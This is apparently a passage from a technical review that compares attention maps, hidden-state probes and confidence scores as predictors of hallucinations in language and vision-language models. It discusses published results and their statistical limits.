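| 100,000 | 26 GB | 10,240 GB |

Storing only the answer's attention rows saves space, but a 200-token answer about a 100,000-token document would still need about 41 GB. The hidden states for those 200 tokens take about 0.05 GB.

Fast attention code, such as FlashAttention, never produces the full table of weights. It works through the text in blocks, keeps running totals and discards the intermediate numbers. In the softmax example from the first section, suppose the first block contains "1937" and "opened". Their exponentials sum to 10.11, so "1937" would have a weight of 0.73 at that point. The next block adds "bridge", which raises the sum to 11.11 and lowers the correct weight to 0.67. The code corrects its running total of the values without storing the new weight.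 Yu and colleagues list attention weights as inaccessible in such code unless someone modifies it. They could capture everything, including the attention weights, with slower attention code, but doing so added 575 to 726 per cent to prompt-processing time.

A replay is therefore often more practical for attention maps. The model can write its answer with the fast code, and someone can later recompute the weights for the few answer tokens and layers they want to examine.

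### Closed models

Both approaches require access to the model's internals. Someone who uses a closed model through a website or programming interface gets its text and sometimes token probabilities. They can't read its hidden states during generation, and they can't replay the text later without the weights. Only the company that runs the model, or someone it gives access to, can do either.

An outsider can instead run the text through an open model. Mrykhin and Malykh tested detectors this way on trivia answers. Each detector generally did best on its own model's answers, but the best detector for any given model's answers was usually the one based on Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested. Like *InterpDetect*, such a detector might flag "1957" as a likely mistake but couldn't show where the closed model got the date.

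## Which approach does better when they are compared directly?

With an open model, researchers can record attention weights, hidden states and output probabilities for the same answers, then check which best predicts whether an answer is right. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for three models that answer questions about images. Hidden-state probes were clearly the best predictors on its main benchmark, but their advantage is less clear on other benchmarks and in other studies. None of these experiments tests whether it matters if the signals are read during generation or afterwards, since a replay would reproduce the same attention weights and hidden states.

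### Four signals from the same answers

The three models were LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. The main benchmark was 1,000 questions from POPE, which is designed to provoke hallucinations, about whether a particular object is in a photograph. Mann and colleagues also used 90 open-ended questions (LLaVA-Bench), 2,000 questions about counting and positions, and 5,000 each from VQAv2, which covers everyday scenes, and TextVQA, which covers text in pictures.

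One study tested whether a sharp attention map is a sign of a trustworthy answer. For each layer, it averaged the attention weights over heads and over the words of the answer to produce one map of the image. It then measured the map's entropy, which is low when the weight is concentrated, and counted the separate regions that held the top 30 per cent of the weight. Across 3,090 questions, the correlation with correctness was −0.012 for entropy and 0.001 for the number of regions, neither measurably different from zero.

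These are the AUROC scores on POPE:

| Signal | LLaVA | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention sharpness | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Output confidence | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Hidden-state probe, best layer | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

Output confidence is the probability the model gave to its own answer. For the third row, the researchers had the model answer each question ten times and recorded the share of answers that matched the most common one. This method needs no labelled examples but takes ten times as much computation. When all ten answers agreed, they were right 90.8 per cent of the time.

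Attention still matters to these models. When Mann and colleagues masked the 30 per cent of image patches with the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma. They don't report masking the same number of other patches for comparison, so some of the fall may come simply from hiding part of the image.

The sharpness measures, entropy and the number of regions, also don't record where the attention weight falls, so a map can count as sharp even when it is concentrated on the wrong object. The results are good evidence that a sharp-looking map is not a reason to trust an answer, but they don't show whether attention to the right place predicts a right answer.

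### Training both sides

The probes were trained on answers labelled right or wrong, while the sharpness measures involved no training, so a classifier trained on attention is a fairer comparison. Mann and colleagues tried two. One used 11 summaries of each map and was right only 52 to 55 per cent of the time. The other, tested on LLaVA, used the maps from all 32 layers and scored 0.725 on POPE. That reduces the probe's lead for LLaVA from 0.45 to 0.23.

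Even 0.725 may be too low an estimate of how well attention can perform. The classifier had 18,432 inputs per answer and about 19 million weights, but the researchers' split left only about 600 POPE questions for training. They had also averaged the attention heads beforehand, which discards the differences between heads that LEMON and the Lookback Lens depend on.

The probe's scores also have problems. Mann and colleagues recommend starting with layer 31, which is the final layer by their numbering, but a linear probe on LLaVA's final layer scored only 0.620. They don't explain the difference. The test sets are also small. The POPE test set had about 200 questions, and Qwen2-VL answers 87.4 per cent of POPE correctly, so the probe's score of 0.971 on that model depends on roughly 25 wrong answers.

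Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025) made a more even comparison in *Reading Between the Lines*. They trained one set of probes on hidden states and another on attention, keeping the attention heads separate, to decide when a model should withhold an answer. Both sets were trained on the same labelled answers to questions about text in images and videos, and the models were Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma 3 12B. Hidden-state probes made the right decision 7.6 per cent more often than the best existing method, and attention probes 6.1 per cent more often. On datasets that the probes had not trained on, attention did better than hidden states. So when both kinds of probe are trained, the advantage of hidden states is small and may disappear on new material.

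### What a yes or no gives away

On a yes/no question, the hidden state contains the answer the model is about to give. If most of a model's mistakes are false yeses, a probe could predict mistakes fairly well by flagging every "yes", without detecting anything about the particular question. Mann and colleagues report no control for this.

We can work out how far this trick could go. Suppose half of the 1,000 questions are about absent objects and all 126 of Qwen2-VL's mistakes are false yeses. It then says "no" 374 times and is always right, and says "yes" 626 times and is wrong in 126 of them. A probe that detected only the answer would have an AUROC of

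374/874 + ½ × 500/874 = 0.71

The first term covers correct "no" answers, which the probe scores as safer than any mistake. The second covers correct "yes" answers, which it scores the same as the mistakes. With equal numbers of present and absent objects, a probe that detects only the answer cannot score above 0.75, however the mistakes are distributed. The probes for LLaVA and Qwen2-VL score above that, so they must detect something besides the answer. PaliGemma's probe, at 0.738, and the attention classifier, at 0.725, are both within the limit.

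*A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) shows what a control could look like. It uses attention to predict whether a model answers correctly when someone has added misleading words to the picture or the sound. The researchers trained a classifier with one answer left out at a time, then tested it on examples with that answer. For comparison, they shuffled the right and wrong labels among examples with the same answer, which preserves each answer's success rate but removes any link between the labels and individual examples. For misleading text with questions about the sound, the classifier was right 70.9 per cent of the time, only slightly more than the 69.7 per cent it scored with shuffled labels. The gap was 13 points for misleading speech with questions about the sound, and 10 for misleading text with questions about the picture.

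### Where plain confidence wins

Outside POPE, the probe often loses to the model's own output probability. Over the three models and four benchmarks, it beat plain confidence in 7 of 12 comparisons. Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, a companion paper from the same group, give these AUROC scores for two of the benchmarks:

| Model | VQAv2, confidence | VQAv2, probe | TextVQA, confidence | TextVQA, probe |
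|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.559 | 0.745 | 0.563 | 0.721 |
| PaliGemma | 0.892 | 0.795 | 0.859 | 0.806 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.892 | 0.778 | 0.774 | 0.852 |

Each method does better in three comparisons. Confidence needs no training or access to hidden states, so a developer working with PaliGemma would have little reason to build the probe for questions like these.

On POPE, by contrast, the ten samples scored around 0.8 at predicting errors and the confidence score around 0.54. This gap is strange if the models replied with a single word, because ten samples then give only a rough estimate of the probability that the confidence score uses directly, and the two should predict errors about equally well. The gap would make sense if the models wrote some reasoning before their yes or no, because the samples could then differ in their reasoning. If they didn't, the confidence scores may be wrong,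 which would mean the probe was compared with a weaker competitor on POPE than it should have been.

### A missed collar and five neurons

One VQAv2 photograph shows a dog with a red collar on a surfboard. When asked whether the dog was wearing a collar, PaliGemma answered no. Its attention was concentrated on a single region and was among the sharpest 15 per cent in the dataset, so anyone who took a sharp map as a sign of reliability would have trusted the answer. The hidden-state probe correctly marked it as unreliable.

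But PaliGemma gave "No" a probability of only 0.546, so its low confidence alone would also have been a warning. Mann and colleagues traced the mistake with the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to the hidden states of earlier layers. "Yes" became more likely up to layer 10, then lost that gain by layer 14. This kind of trace compares the correct answer with the alternatives, so it can help explain a known mistake but can't detect one when the correct answer is unknown.

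They also tested whether the models' answers depend on the neurons the probe reads (here, single numbers in the hidden state). For LLaVA's layer 31, they trained a probe that uses as few neurons as possible and set the five most important ones to zero. Accuracy on 200 questions fell from 54.5 to 52.5 per cent, a difference of four questions. On questions about identifying objects, it fell from 100 to 91.7 per cent. Setting five random neurons to zero made no difference, and neither did setting only the most important one to zero. One figure caption gives much larger effects for single neurons, but it contradicts the paper's table and text.

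In the other two models, even large changes had little effect. PaliGemma lost one point out of 97 when the researchers zeroed 1,000 of the 2,048 numbers in layer 15. Qwen2-VL gained two points when they zeroed 2,000 of 3,584 in layer 25. Each of these tests used only 100 questions. Mann and colleagues conclude that reliability is concentrated in a few late neurons in LLaVA and spread widely in the other models. Four questions is thin support for the claim about LLaVA. The test also measures whether the model's answers depend on these neurons, which doesn't show that the model uses them to track its own reliability.

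### The same comparison on text

With written sources, attention has a better record. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What are Models Thinking about?*, trained classifiers on one signal at a time and had each predict whether an answer was hallucinated. They used two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama-2 and Vicuna, and two datasets, HaluEval and a set of news summaries. The table shows the percentage of answers classified correctly:

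| Signal | Llama, HaluEval | Llama, summaries | Vicuna, HaluEval | Vicuna, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratio | 75 | 83 | 82 | 87 |
| Attention to key words | 70 | 72 | 83 | 86 |
| Attention sharpness | 60 | 61 | 66 | 63 |
| Hidden state, last layer | 76 | 74 | 76 | 78 |
| Joint probability of the answer | 54 | 63 | 63 | 67 |

The lookback ratio beat the hidden state in three of the four columns and trailed it by one point in the fourth. (In Wang and colleagues' formula, the ratio covers attention to all earlier tokens, including those in the answer so far.) Sharpness was again the weakest of the attention measures, so its poor results on images don't apply to attention measures in general.

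Wang and colleagues used only the last layer's hidden state, however, and a middle layer might have done better, since LLaVA's last layer was a poor choice in the image study. Neither signal transferred well to new material. With Llama, classifiers trained on the summaries and tested on real search questions were right 66 per cent of the time with the lookback ratio and 55 per cent with the hidden state. Those trained on HaluEval were right only 50 per cent of the time on the same questions with either signal.

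*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) favours hidden states much more strongly. It compares probes, attention entropy and two methods based on repeated sampling, over 12 combinations of text model and dataset. In every combination, the best probe beat the best sampling method by at least 0.367 AUROC. Sampling never scored above 0.55, compared with the 0.8 it reached on POPE. This may be because the right and wrong answers came with the datasets, in which case asking the model the same question again gives both answers the same score.

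Attention entropy did well only on HaluEval's questions, where it classified 80 to 86 per cent of answers correctly. It worked even in the first layer, before the model had done much with the text, so I suspect it reflects a surface difference between the right and wrong answers, such as their length.

Developers can use hidden states and attention together. NVIDIA's *UniProbe* combines them in one detector for models that process images. NVIDIA reports that using it during generation reduces hallucinated objects by up to 55 per cent and makes answers take 6 per cent longer.

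### The right region and the wrong answer

*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured where attention falls, which sharpness does not capture. It used images in which people had marked the region containing the evidence. In the deeper layers, the marked region received much more attention than the rest of the image, even when the model's answer was wrong.

To turn this into a tool, the researchers used about 100 labelled examples to pick the 10% of a model's layers whose attention best matched the marked regions. They then removed isolated bright spots from the resulting map. Across six models, the map separated evidence patches from other patches with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.85. Averaging over all layers gave 0.57 to 0.76, so the choice of layers matters a great deal.

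They then darkened the parts of the image that had received little attention and asked the question again. The share of exactly correct answers rose by an average of 5.67 percentage points across eight models. Because of software problems, the researchers used Qwen2.5-VL's attention map for four of the models, so those gains show only that another model's map was useful. The other four used maps from their own model family and gained 4.6 to 6.5 points.

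Liu and colleagues say that the models see the evidence but fail to believe it. I think "see" is too strong, because attention to a patch doesn't show which details the heads gathered from it. The second run shows that the highlighted region helps, since changing the image changed the answers, but not what caused the original mistake.

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) has similar examples with altered images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended to the changed details of flags, car logos and three-legged animals, but still miscounted. Similarly, Sun and colleagues found that, with text, Llama usually attended to relevant passages before writing something unsupported.

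The total amount of attention to an image can also mislead. In captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, real objects receive more attention on average than hallucinated ones. But Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *HaloProbe*, found that at most positions in the caption, hallucinated objects received as much attention or more. An example with made-up numbers shows how both can be true:

| | Early in the caption | Late in the caption | Share that come early | Average |
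|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real objects | 0.30 | 0.20 | 80% | 0.28 |
| Hallucinated objects | 0.32 | 0.22 | 20% | 0.24 |

Attention to the image falls as the caption goes on, and hallucinated objects tend to appear late, which lowers their average attention. Repetition also skews the comparison, because real objects are repeated more often and repeated mentions get less attention than first mentions. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference in attention between real and hallucinated objects largely disappeared. They therefore built their detector on the attention of individual heads and layers, along with position, repetition and the model's confidence.

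### Better at what?

Most of these studies score a signal by how well it predicts errors. Hidden-state probes score highest when the test resembles the training data, although trained attention classifiers come close in some studies and win in others, and plain confidence sometimes beats the probe. Judging an attention map by how sharp it looks, without training a classifier, is close to useless on images.

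For someone who wants to know which evidence the model used, an attention map is more useful than a probe that gives one score per answer, because the map can point to a sentence or a part of the picture. Liu and colleagues show that a carefully chosen map often points to the evidence a person would choose. This can even make the map worse at predicting errors, because a map that highlights the right region whether or not the answer is right can't be used to separate right answers from wrong ones.

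However, agreement with a person's choice measures only plausibility. None of the comparisons in this section uses deletion tests to score both attention and hidden states on how well they identify the evidence the model used.

Signals can also be compared by how well they help a person decide whether to accept an answer, but the evidence on this is old and limited. In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021), people looked at an image and a question, judged whether a model would answer correctly, and earned a bonus for accuracy. They were right 57.18 per cent of the time without attention maps and 56.87 per cent with them. The maps helped more when combined with a second map of regions likely to cause errors, especially when attention fell on the relevant region but the answer was wrong.

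Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020) reported a more encouraging result in *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*. Their explanations helped people predict whether a system would answer correctly, and helped most when its answer was wrong. But they offered several kinds of explanation together, so the improvement can't be credited to attention maps alone.

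No controlled study seems to have compared attention maps with live probe scores for this purpose. A study could show the same answers to four groups of people, giving one group an attention map, one a probe's warning, one the model's plain confidence and one nothing extra. It could then count how many wrong answers each group accepted and how many right ones it rejected. The probe might not help people most even if it had the highest AUROC, because they could ignore a bare number or trust it too much.
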